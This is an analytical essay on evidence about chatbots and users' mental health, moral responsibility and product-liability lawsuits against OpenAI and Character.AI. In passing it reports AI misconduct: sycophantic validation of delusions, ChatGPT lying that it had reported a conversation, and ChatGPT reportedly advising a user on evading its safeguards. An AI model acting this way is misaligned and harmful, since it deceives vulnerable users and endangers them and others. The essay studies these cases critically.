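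Rottenberg clearly used a chatbot, but whether it made things worse depends partly on what she would have done without it. She might have told her therapist, or told nobody.

A chatbot can also make things worse without changing the outcome. If it tells a paranoid man that his neighbours are watching him, it adds to his fear, but his illness might have put him in hospital that month anyway. Nobody can rerun the month without the chatbot, so a judgment about its effect on him has to rest on clues, such as who first mentioned the neighbours, how soon he acted on the idea and whether he had been ill before. Courts have their own rules for weighing such clues. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that the initial filings in lawsuits against the company often leave out many relevant circumstances.

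### What OpenAI's estimates count

The best-known figures on distressed users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The last column of the table below applies its percentages to a billion weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
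| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.5 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

Reports of these estimates give different numbers of people because ChatGPT's user base has kept growing. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the number with signs of psychosis or mania at 560,000, based on 800 million users. Bengio and colleagues apply the same percentage to 700 million users and get about 490,000.

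OpenAI wrote definitions of each sign, asked outside clinicians to review them and searched for matching conversations. It acknowledges that this produces some false alarms, as any search for rare cases does. If the search wrongly flagged only 3 users in 10,000, those errors would make up more than 40% of the 0.07% figure. OpenAI does not say how many of its flags are wrong. The three groups also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

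The estimates are for a single week. If different people are in crisis each week, the number over a year could be much higher. The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT caused the crises. A woman who writes to ChatGPT during a manic episode counts towards the 0.07% even if she has had such episodes since the 1990s.

OpenAI's February 2026 update gave no new percentages. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a November study of people with serious mental health problems who use chatbots for support, still cites the 0.15% figure for suicidal planning. OpenAI has warned that later estimates may not be comparable with the current ones because its methods change. A lower figure next time could mean that fewer users are in distress or that OpenAI has narrowed its definition.

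### How many users would die anyway

More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Worldwide, roughly 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect on suicide and its users died at the worldwide rate, the expected number of deaths among them in a year would be

1,000,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 90,000.

That is about 1,700 a week. Some of these people would have used ChatGPT in their last days, and some would have told it how they felt. Reporters and lawyers would therefore find distressing final conversations even if ChatGPT had never changed anyone's mind about suicide.

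The same calculation doesn't show that ChatGPT is safe. If ChatGPT changed the suicide rate among its users by 1%, 900 more or 900 fewer people would die each year. Either effect would be very hard to see in national statistics, because suicide rates change for many other reasons. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* notes that the American rate rose by 37% between 2000 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed.

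ChatGPT's users also differ from the world's population in age, income and country. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) cites World Health Organization figures showing that 73% of suicides happen in low- and middle-income countries and that suicide is the third leading cause of death among people aged 15 to 29. At 14 deaths per 100,000, close to the American rate, the expected number among a billion users would be 140,000. The choice of base rate changes the expected number by 50,000, more than fifty times the effect of a 1% rise. Even with a complete count of users' suicides, researchers would therefore need a much better comparison group than the world's population to tell whether ChatGPT had caused any.

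A change in the overall suicide rate also would not show what happened to individuals. If ChatGPT prevented 2,000 suicides in a year and brought about 1,100 others, it would have saved lives on balance and the rate would fall by 1%, but 1,100 families would have lost a relative who would otherwise still be alive.

### Why heavy users may be worse off to begin with

Studies often find that heavy chatbot users have worse mental health. One possible reason is selection, meaning people already at higher risk are more likely to become heavy users.

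Heavy chatbot users could have a higher rate of psychosis even if chatbots caused none of it, because people prone to psychosis might be more likely to use them heavily. Suppose that 20,000 people in a city of a million are prone to psychosis and have a 1% chance of an episode in a given year, while everyone else has a 0.01% chance. If 30% of the vulnerable people and 10% of the rest use chatbots heavily, and chatbots have no effect, there would be about 70 episodes among the 104,000 heavy users and 228 among the other 896,000 people. The rate among heavy users would be 2.6 times the rate among everyone else. Researchers can correct for this if they know who is vulnerable, but many people have no diagnosis until they fall ill.

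Reverse causation is the possibility that the illness leads to the chatbot use. A man in the early stages of mania may sleep three hours a night, be full of ideas, and have only a chatbot to talk to at four in the morning. If he later has a breakdown, his family may find thousands of messages from the weeks before it. He may have written them because he was already manic.

Neither explanation rules out harm. An illness can lead someone to use a chatbot, which can then make the illness worse. Bengio and colleagues raise this concern because the studies they review suggest that existing vulnerabilities lead to heavier use and that chatbots might amplify delusions in vulnerable people. The trials of companion chatbots avoid self-selection by assigning people at random, but they tested light use and were too small to detect a change in something as rare as psychosis.

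Selection also affects which cases become known. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots have harmed them. About half came from the people affected and the rest from people who knew them. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 of those. Four reports described a suicide. The form asked about harm, so someone whom a chatbot had talked out of suicide would have had no reason to fill it in.

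The reports are also weak evidence of whether the problems began before the chatbot use. Social isolation was the most common outcome, at 57%, but companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot, so some of these people may already have been isolated. The clinicians suspected a new mental illness in 45% of cases. Whether the illness was new is important for judging if the harm would have happened anyway, but two raters working separately had low agreement on this (Cohen's kappa 0.35).

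Of the 86 people who gave a date, most placed the start of the harm between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o and extended ChatGPT's memory to earlier conversations. They add that growing use could also explain the cluster. The timing of the form could be another explanation, since it opened in August 2025, when people would have remembered harm from that spring and summer most clearly.

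### What psychiatric records show

Medical records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on people volunteering their stories. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues in Denmark searched nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients' records from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found 126 patients, and the notes on 38 of them suggested that a chatbot might have done harm. The most common problems were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Less attention went to the 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

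In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg", because staff had not routinely asked about chatbots and could record only what came up. That is probably true of how often patients used chatbots, but it is less certain for harm, because the researchers also counted cases in which a chatbot was merely the object of a delusion. For example, a man who believes that ChatGPT controls the weather might otherwise have believed that a satellite did. Mentions of chatbots in the records rose over time, but Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff.

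A later study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), separated these possibilities more carefully. Of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, 73 had a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI in their records. In 28 of these cases, the notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and the remaining 17 had used AI for ordinary things such as finding recipes.

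The researchers then classified the chatbot's role in the 28 cases where psychosis had worsened. They judged that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and had become the object of delusions in six. It seemed to have set off new symptoms in only three previously healthy people. Most of the 28 had a psychiatric history, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. If the classifications are right, the records are much stronger evidence that chatbots make some people worse than that these people would otherwise have stayed well. But the researchers based the classifications on clinicians' notes and did not have the chat logs.

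For 17 of the 28 patients, this was their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than in either of the other groups. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be particularly vulnerable. Another possible explanation is that doctors ask new patients more about the preceding weeks, and so are more likely to learn that they used a chatbot.

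Of the study's 28 cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. But the period after the release made up more than half of the study, and chatbot use was growing throughout it, so more cases would be expected after the release even if GPT-4o was no more harmful than earlier models.

Bergson and colleagues put the prevalence of AI psychosis at 0.013% and say this "converges" with OpenAI's estimates. The comparison is misleading because the two figures measure such different things that they could be close only by coincidence. The first is the share of mental health patients whose records, over more than three years, describe a chatbot worsening their psychosis. OpenAI's is the share of all users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in one week, for any reason.

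Neither records study can establish how risky chatbots are for patients who use them, because the number who did is unknown in both. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German hospital clinic, cites estimates that 25% to 50% of the people surveyed use chatbots for their mental health, but reports that such estimates are largely lacking for patients. If 1,000 of the Vanderbilt patients with psychosis had used a chatbot intensively, 28 cases would be alarming, but the risk would look much smaller if 20,000 had.

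### What expert reviews conclude

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that systematic studies were lacking and that there was "no clear evidence" that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem. The Vanderbilt study has since added a systematic search of records, but had no comparable group of patients who did not use chatbots. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, also concludes that the reported cases cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

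That October, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in Futurism, in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, that chatbots "Appear to Be Causing Serious Psychological Harms". The article describes a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London, which links extensive chatbot use to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms, harmful advice and self-harm. It also mentions possible benefits, such as short-term relief from loneliness. The paper draws on existing research, so it does not supply the missing comparison, and reporting a link is a much weaker claim than the headline's "Appear to Be Causing".

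The lack of clear evidence does not show that chatbots are safe. None of the studies described here could detect a 1% rise in suicides among ChatGPT users, although such a rise would mean hundreds of deaths a year. Doctors often advise caution before anyone has proved a cause. Østergaard says his study does not document a causal link, yet he thinks enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. His warning is reasonable for these patients, since agreement from a chatbot can plausibly strengthen a delusion and most of these patients can get help elsewhere. But it is not evidence that chatbots are making the whole population more psychotic.

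Østergaard has also called for detailed case reports from clinics, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. In one such report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the patient's doctors considered the chatbot one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour, treatment and decline, rather than the primary cause of the psychosis. A doctor who knows the patient can judge this far better than someone counting keywords in 200,000 records.

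### Data that could settle the question

Companies know who used their chatbots, for how long, and what both sides wrote. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters reporting, describes OpenAI's first report on teenagers, published that October. Teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break. In nearly half of the conversations where ChatGPT suggested a break, the teenager stopped within five minutes.

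OpenAI presents the last figure as a sign that its reminders work. But many teenagers would have stopped within five minutes anyway, and the figure does not show how many. The company could find out by withholding the reminder from a random group of users and comparing them with users who received it. The same method would work for more serious questions. For instance, before giving everyone a version designed to challenge delusions more firmly, a company could release it to a random half of its users for a few weeks.

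Size would be no obstacle for most outcomes. For a rare event, a rough rule for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 16p / d²,

where p is the usual rate and d is the change the researchers want to be able to detect, with an 80% chance of success. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, detecting a 10% change would take about 2.3 million people per group. ChatGPT has more than enough users for that. Detecting a 20% change in suicides over a year would take about 4.4 million per group, but detecting a 1% change would take about 1.8 billion, which is more people than ChatGPT has.

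Past releases might also help show whether chatbots cause delusions. OpenAI gave users the sycophantic version of GPT-4o without their asking for it and withdrew it a few days later. If some users received it before others, OpenAI could compare how often signs of delusion appeared in the two groups, although a few days may be too short for an effect that usually builds over weeks.

Bengio and colleagues note that outside researchers have had limited access to such data. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, announced an evaluation that drew on anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use their chatbots for mental health support. Transluce used this information to make simulated conversations more realistic. The simulations help show how chatbots respond to people in crisis, but not whether using a chatbot makes people ill or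 helps them recover.

Even complete chat logs would leave out much of what happens to users. If a new version were colder, users might stop confiding in it, and the share whose chats show signs of suicidal planning would fall without anyone being safer. A user who stops writing may have recovered, switched to another chatbot, entered hospital or died. To tell these apart, researchers would have to link chat records to medical and death records, with users' consent and strict limits on access. People who consent may differ from those who don't, but researchers would still learn far more by randomly assigning the volunteers to different versions of a chatbot and comparing their outcomes than by counting the cases reported in newspapers.

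## Who is morally responsible

Proving that a chatbot contributed to a death would not settle who was to blame. If a loose roof tile kills a passer-by, the tile caused the death, but any blame falls on the owner who knew it was loose and left it there.

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The person must have had enough control over their actions, which on one common view means they could have acted otherwise. They must also have known enough about what they were doing and its possible consequences.

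Philosophers disagree about how much knowledge blame requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* asks whether people must be aware of what makes their conduct wrong, or if it is enough that they could have been. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024), which concerns military uses of civilian AI, points out that someone who throws a rock at another person's head can't escape responsibility by refusing to think about where it will land. It therefore seems enough that the person could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

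### Chatbots, users, parents and regulators

A chatbot probably meets neither condition. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that we can judge a language model's output by moral standards, but that the model is not a suitable subject of moral responsibility. Marc Champagne, however, mentions a philosopher who thinks we may blame robots even though they cannot feel. Blame normally invites a response such as remorse or an apology, but *Chatbot apologies*, by Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, argues that chatbots only echo the words people use when they apologise. ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI, and it could just as easily have produced a moving apology for the lie.

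Adult users decide what to type and what to do afterwards, so they often have the knowledge and control that moral responsibility requires. But delusion can remove that knowledge, and despair can weaken that control. A man who attacks his neighbour because he believes she is about to kill him is less to blame than one who attacks her because he dislikes her.

Parents have authority over a child's use of a chatbot, but often know little about it. OpenAI says that even parents who link their ChatGPT accounts to a teenager's cannot read the conversations. We can blame a father who knows that his daughter talks to a chatbot about dying every night and does nothing, but it would be unfair to blame him if he had no idea.

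Regulators don't control individual chatbot replies, but they can require testing and reporting. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people inspecting AI companies' safety systems are those who make money from the technology (*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). If he is right, lawmakers who have heard the warnings share responsibility for allowing this to continue.

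That leaves the companies, which know more about their chatbots than anyone else and can change them whenever they like.

### The argument from control and monitoring

Voinea, Register and colleagues set out the case against the companies in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026). The title refers to Goethe's novel about a young man's suicide, a book that reportedly led some readers to kill themselves. The paper treats talking to a chatbot as a game of make-believe. Users may know that a chatbot isn't a person and still be moved by it, as readers are by a character in a novel.

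A novelist decides every word before publication but can do little about the book afterwards. A video game studio gives players some freedom and can still change the rules. A chatbot company has less say than either over any particular sentence, which might suggest that it is less responsible for what happens. Voinea and colleagues argue that it is more responsible. Their argument comes down to four premises:

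1. People are responsible for harm to which their creations contribute if a reasonably prudent person would have foreseen that kind of harm and taken steps to reduce it, and they did not.
2. Chatbot companies can foresee the main kinds of harm, because they can monitor conversations and know how they designed the product.
3. They keep some control after release, because they can add safeguards or change a chatbot's personality at any time.
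4. They design chatbots in ways that blur the line between fiction and reality, so the user's own part in the conversation does not excuse them.

Companies are responsible for foreseeable harms that they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent, even though they cannot fully control what a chatbot writes.

Replika's removal of erotic role-play shows that companies keep control of their chatbots. As examples of how fiction and reality blur, the paper cites chatbots that remember past conversations, appear in the same kind of window as messages from friends, and write things like "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday". It calls the result "leaky" fiction.

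The paper's abstract makes a broader claim than these premises support: companies are responsible "when chatbot use leads to harm". That would include a company that had taken every reasonable precaution. The paper's conclusion refers only to certain harms, and adds that a company may have to withdraw its product if grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts.

Make-believe also fits some cases better than others. A woman who asks ChatGPT how to reduce her epilepsy medicine is not pretending, and neither is a man who believes the chatbot has uncovered a plot against him. Louise Vennells of the University of Exeter reports that Tom Roberts, who also compares chatbots to fictional characters, worries that a chatbot's charm lowers users' guard when conversations turn to real subjects. The premises about foresight and control don't depend on anyone thinking of chatbots as fiction.

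### The responsibility gap

A well-known objection to the premise about foresight comes from Andreas Matthias, who argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the makers of machines that learn can no longer predict what those machines will do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that chatbots are a more convincing example of this gap than other machines. ChatGPT's promise to Brooks looks like a good example, since nobody at OpenAI made it.

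Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides responses to these gaps into three kinds: doubting that they exist, accepting them without much concern, and treating them as a serious problem. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds no consensus on a solution.

A chatbot company can foresee that some replies will be dangerous, even though it can't predict which ones, and this removes most of the difficulty in holding it responsible. Suppose one in 100,000 replies to people in distress is dangerous. A company whose chatbot sends ten million such replies a week should then expect about a hundred dangerous ones. A brewery is in the same position when it knows that some bottles will burst but not which. OpenAI knew of this kind of failure by August 2025, when it wrote that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations.

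Kiener (2025) argues that harm from AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) likewise holds that autonomous systems often only seem to create one, because people, including the developers, remain at least partly responsible for what the systems do. After one of its self-driving cars hit a bus, Google accepted some of the responsibility.

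A gap in responsibility may remain for new kinds of harm. Voinea and colleagues concede that some risks are unpredictable, and the first company whose chatbot convinced a user that he had discovered a new physics may have had no reason to expect it. But this excuse does not last long once such cases are known. It is also weaker if the company could have found the problem by looking, as OpenAI could have if it had tested its April 2025 update for sycophancy.

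The premise about control is weaker for models that anyone can download, because the developer, like a novelist, can't change copies that other people already have. The developer is responsible mainly for the decision to release the model, and whoever runs a service on it is responsible for the rest. The three American companies whose chatbots Aaronson and Moreno (2026) tested say that keeping their models closed gives them better control over replies, which makes it hard for them to claim they have no control when something goes wrong.

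### The user's choices and attempts at evasion

Edward Harcourt (2025), in *What should we do about chatbots?*, argues that we must educate users to see chatbots as tools and not as new members of the human community. This is sensible, but most adults probably see them that way already. The premise that chatbots blur fiction and reality is weak for these adults. Someone who enjoys flirting with a chatbot, knows what it is and spends their rent money on a subscription is mainly responsible for the consequences.

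Education helps less when people know that a chatbot is a program and are attached to it anyway. A company also undermines that education when it has its chatbot tell them it missed them. But the main reason users' choices don't excuse a company is that two people can both be responsible for the same thing. If a man drives home drunk, he is to blame, and so may be the friend who kept filling his glass and handed him the keys.

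Users who deliberately get round safeguards are harder for the argument to deal with. OpenAI says that the teenager Adam Raine "misused" ChatGPT and ignored its suggestions to seek help, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. In general, the more skill and persistence it takes to defeat a safeguard, the more responsible the user is for what follows. A company can have done enough to prevent harm even if a determined user can still get past its safeguards.

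Companies can foresee that users will try to evade safeguards. In its April 2026 statement on safety, OpenAI listed sophisticated evasion attempts among the hard cases it was working on. Persistent users can also get past safeguards that look strong. If a chatbot refuses 99% of forbidden requests, a user who makes 200 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. It would therefore be reasonable to expect a company to notice repeated attempts, and not only to judge each message separately.

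### The price of monitoring

Voinea and colleagues base much of their case on companies' ability to monitor conversations. That ability alone does little to show that companies are morally responsible. A landlord who installed microphones in every bedroom would hear some cries for help, but we don't blame landlords for not installing them. Voinea and colleagues also admit that monitoring tools have trouble with sarcasm, idioms and context.

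The argument does not require most of the monitoring. A company can discover that its chatbot responds badly to suicidal users by testing it with invented ones, as outside researchers have done, and can then fix the fault for everyone without reading real conversations. It does need to examine real conversations to find a particular person in danger. A company that, to protect privacy, chose not to do this and said so clearly might not be to blame for missing that person, but it would still be to blame if its chatbot encouraged them to attempt suicide.

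OpenAI cannot fully rely on this defence, because it already scans conversations automatically and trained staff review those its systems flag. Users lose privacy through this monitoring, so they can fairly expect the company to act sensibly on what it finds.

### A novelist, a bartender, a toy maker and a therapist

People often use familiar cases to decide what chatbot companies owe their users. The comparison with a novelist is the most favourable to the companies, since few people blame Goethe for his readers' deaths. But Goethe wrote the same words for everybody, while a chatbot replies to each user individually, including a desperate one writing at three in the morning.

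A chatbot that keeps flattering someone who is becoming manic can be compared to a bartender, who serves one customer at a time, watches the effect and can stop. But the chatbot has only the user's words to go on, while a bartender can see a customer swaying and knows roughly what eight whiskies do. The same conversation may also steady one person and unsettle another. No person is there to step in, so the company has to decide in advance when the chatbot should stop.

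A chatbot company should expect that lonely people will confide in a homework helper, just as a toy maker must expect that children will put small parts in their mouths, whatever the box says. Unlike a toy, however, a chatbot adapts to its user, and the company still controls it after release.

Comparing chatbots to therapists is the least favourable comparison for the companies. MacCarthy, in *AI companies should be liable for the illegal conduct of AI chatbots*, argues that companies must take responsibility for their services when these mimic the services people provide. This seems right if a company advertises its chatbot as a therapist. Most companies don't, and a general assistant has neither examined the user nor agreed to treat him. OpenAI has argued in court that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler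 Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Even if it is right, it could still owe users the care that a bartender or a toy maker owes.

### An adult who ignores advice to seek help

In a hypothetical case, a 40-year-old man tells a chatbot that he wants to die. It refuses to help him do it and urges him to call a crisis line, but he ignores the advice. Over three weeks he finds a way past the safeguards, gets the information he wanted and kills himself.

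The man was an adult who worked hard to defeat measures meant to protect him, but his despair may have left him with little control, and blaming him would be heartless. If the company tested those measures properly, corrected the weaknesses it knew about and watched for repeated attempts to get around them, it did what it reasonably could, and it played some part in his death without being to blame for it. If it left a known weakness in place because fixing it would annoy other users, it is partly to blame, however many times the chatbot recommended a crisis line.

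OpenAI cites similar numbers in its defence. It says ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also says ChatGPT refused the Tumbler Ridge shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Both cases differ somewhat from the imagined man's. Raine was 16, and the shooter, who was 18 at the time of the attack, had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor, according to a ruling quoted in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

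The figures show that the safeguards often worked, but not how often they failed, and one dangerous answer may matter more than a hundred good ones. The figures also count against the company, because each of a chatbot's 1,800 refusals to one user is a reason to look more closely at that user.

The shooter's reaction is better evidence for OpenAI. According to 凤凰网, the company says that after a series of cautious replies she complained about the new version and said she would use other AI tools. It says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If that is accurate, the safeguards did frustrate her. But the plaintiffs allege that the autumn 2025 updates made violent content easier to get, and Mother Jones has reported that ChatGPT itself advised her on avoiding its safeguards. If that report is right, her evasion excuses OpenAI much less, because its product helped her.

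### A conversation the company's own software flagged

If an automated system flags 500,000 conversations and nobody has time to open them, no employee knows what is in any particular one. But the company installed the system to find out, and it decided how many reviewers to hire. If a flagged user later kills someone, the company can't excuse itself simply by saying that nobody had read the chat.

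In the Tumbler Ridge case, staff at the chatbot's developer had read the user's conversations. They banned the account in June 2025 and decided not to tell the police. There was no responsibility gap, because people considered the matter and made that choice.

The two sides dispute the facts that determine how blameworthy the choice was. O'Leary wrote that, based on what OpenAI could see at the time, the account did not meet its threshold for a referral. Victims and their families allege that the company's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Canadian police. Some also allege that public relations officials overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs had been involved in the decision, and denied that public relations played any part.

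If OpenAI's account is correct, its staff made a judgment that turned out terribly, and their responsibility depends on whether their threshold was reasonable given what they knew in June 2025. If the plaintiffs are right, the company knew about the danger and put its image first, which would be far worse. Even then, it would be responsible for failing to give a warning that might have prevented the deaths, which is a lesser wrong than the killings.

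### Responsibility that is shared but not diluted

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes "mutual deflection", in which engineers, designers, platform owners, regulators and users can each play down their own responsibility by pointing to the others and to the complexity of the system. This tactic assumes that a fixed amount of responsibility is divided among the parties, so each one's share shrinks as more become involved.

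Indiana University's *Who is responsible* illustrates the problem with dividing blame among contributors. A man who wants to kill a rival trapped in a pit recruits a million people to drop in one grain of sand each. If they divided the blame in proportion to the sand, each would bear almost no guilt, although together they had buried someone alive. The alternative is that sharing responsibility does not by itself reduce it.

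In a more ordinary example, two lifeguards are both looking at their phones while a child drowns. Either could have saved her. Each is as much to blame as if he had been the only lifeguard there, and a third inattentive lifeguard would not make the other two less to blame.

On this view, some people can be more responsible than others. How much blame each person deserves depends on what they did, what they could have foreseen and how much they could control. An engineer who improved a chatbot's spelling deserves little blame if it later encourages a suicide. An executive who ignored warnings about such replies deserves a lot, and would deserve just as much if the regulator had also been negligent. Similarly, a killer's guilt does not reduce the blame that a careless company may deserve.

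Compensation works differently, because the total payments should not exceed the loss. Once one party has paid a family in full, the others owe it no money, but each may still owe it an apology.

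## Product or speech: the dispute in the courts

Most of the families who have sued chatbot companies for compensation rely on product liability and negligence, which American courts developed for things like faulty cars and careless drivers. The companies reply that chatbots produce words, which the law treats differently from physical products. So far judges have mostly ruled on whether and where the cases may proceed. In the rulings described here, no judge decided whether a chatbot caused anyone's death.

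### What a plaintiff has to prove

Under product liability law, a manufacturer must pay when its defective product injures someone, even if the manufacturer was careful. The plaintiff has to show that there was a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused an injury, and that the injury did damage for which a court can award money. Each must be more likely than not.

The suits against OpenAI allege that the company failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about, and that its product's design was defective. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits, taking into account whether a safer design was feasible. The suit on behalf of Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate relies on consumers' expectations, arguing that nobody would expect a chatbot to validate a user's paranoid delusions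 and put the user's family at risk, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

Proving that a safer design was feasible may be harder. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses some words over others. If nobody can trace a reply to a design decision, it is hard to say which decision was defective. But plaintiffs may not need to identify the decision, because experts could send the same messages to another version of the chatbot. If that version rarely gives the dangerous reply, that is good evidence that a safer design was possible. The DelusionEval researchers ran a similar test by replaying old conversations to newer models. The company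 could still object that it did not know how to build the safer version at the time.

Negligence concerns the company's conduct instead of the product's condition. The plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused damage. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the idea of a breach into a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

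B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an extra check on very long conversations would cost $5 million a year and prevent one death every two years, and a court values a death at $20 million. Then P × L is $10 million a year, and leaving out the check is careless. If the check also interrupts so many harmless conversations that other users lose the equivalent of $8 million, B rises to $13 million and leaving it out is reasonable. These figures are invented and juries rarely do the sum, but arguments about monitoring and false alarms are largely arguments about B.

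A plaintiff must also show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defect or the carelessness. Statistics alone can show this only if the effect is large. If a product multiplies the rate of some injury by R, it accounts for

(R − 1) / R

of the injuries among its users, which is more than half only if R is greater than 2. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, it would account for about one in a hundred of their suicides, and no family could show from that figure that theirs was the one. Families therefore depend on chat logs, and on experts who can say how a person's state of mind changed over the conversations.

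### When a person's own act comes in between

In every death case, somebody's decision came between the chatbot's words and the death. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that ended anyone else's legal responsibility. They made exceptions, mainly when the defendant was a hospital or prison with custody of the person, or had caused the mental illness that led to the suicide.

Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI over the death of her son Sewell Setzer, conceded that the company never had physical custody of him. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida nevertheless found in her *Order* (2025) that Garcia had alleged a duty of care. Florida law imposes this duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control it.

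Someone else's crime can also break the chain of causation, unless the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a shopkeeper who sells a gun to a man who has just threatened to shoot his wife is still partly responsible if the man shoots her. According to Law360, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman at Florida State University planned. If a jury agreed, this exception probably wouldn't help the plaintiff.

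The Tumbler Ridge families have stronger evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the harm, because its staff had read the shooter's conversations months before the attack. Seven suits filed in federal court in San Francisco allege that OpenAI negligently failed to report her and gave her a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits and denies that it had a special duty to warn.

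Some plaintiffs also rely on criminal law, because breaking a safety statute can count as negligence in itself. Four of the California suits over suicides invoke the state's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. It will be hard to prove that the company acted deliberately, since no employee wrote the replies.

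### Whether a chatbot is a product

OpenAI's court filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review. The label matters because strict liability, which doesn't require carelessness, covers only products. A service provider is normally liable only for negligence, so if OpenAI won this argument, it would weaken a family's case without ending it.

Courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopaedia. The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. A chatbot's explanation of Stoicism resembles the encyclopaedia, but a week-by-week schedule it gives for giving up an epilepsy drug is closer to the chart.

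Plaintiffs answer by distinguishing an app's design from the ideas in it. Judge Conway relied partly on a Florida case against the taxi service Lyft, whose app had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone. The injured person's claim concerned the app's design, and that court treated the app as a product.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor and legal blogger Eric Goldman calls this distinction illusory. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that its design is itself a form of expression. He is right about some features, such as sycophancy, which consists entirely of a tendency in the chatbot's replies. But lawyers can describe a missing age check without quoting any chats. The plaintiffs' lawyers in California complain of both kinds of feature, including a memory that stores intimate details,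 constant availability, humanlike mannerisms and flattery. If courts keep the distinction, claims about age checks will be easier to win than claims about flattery, even where the flattery did more harm.

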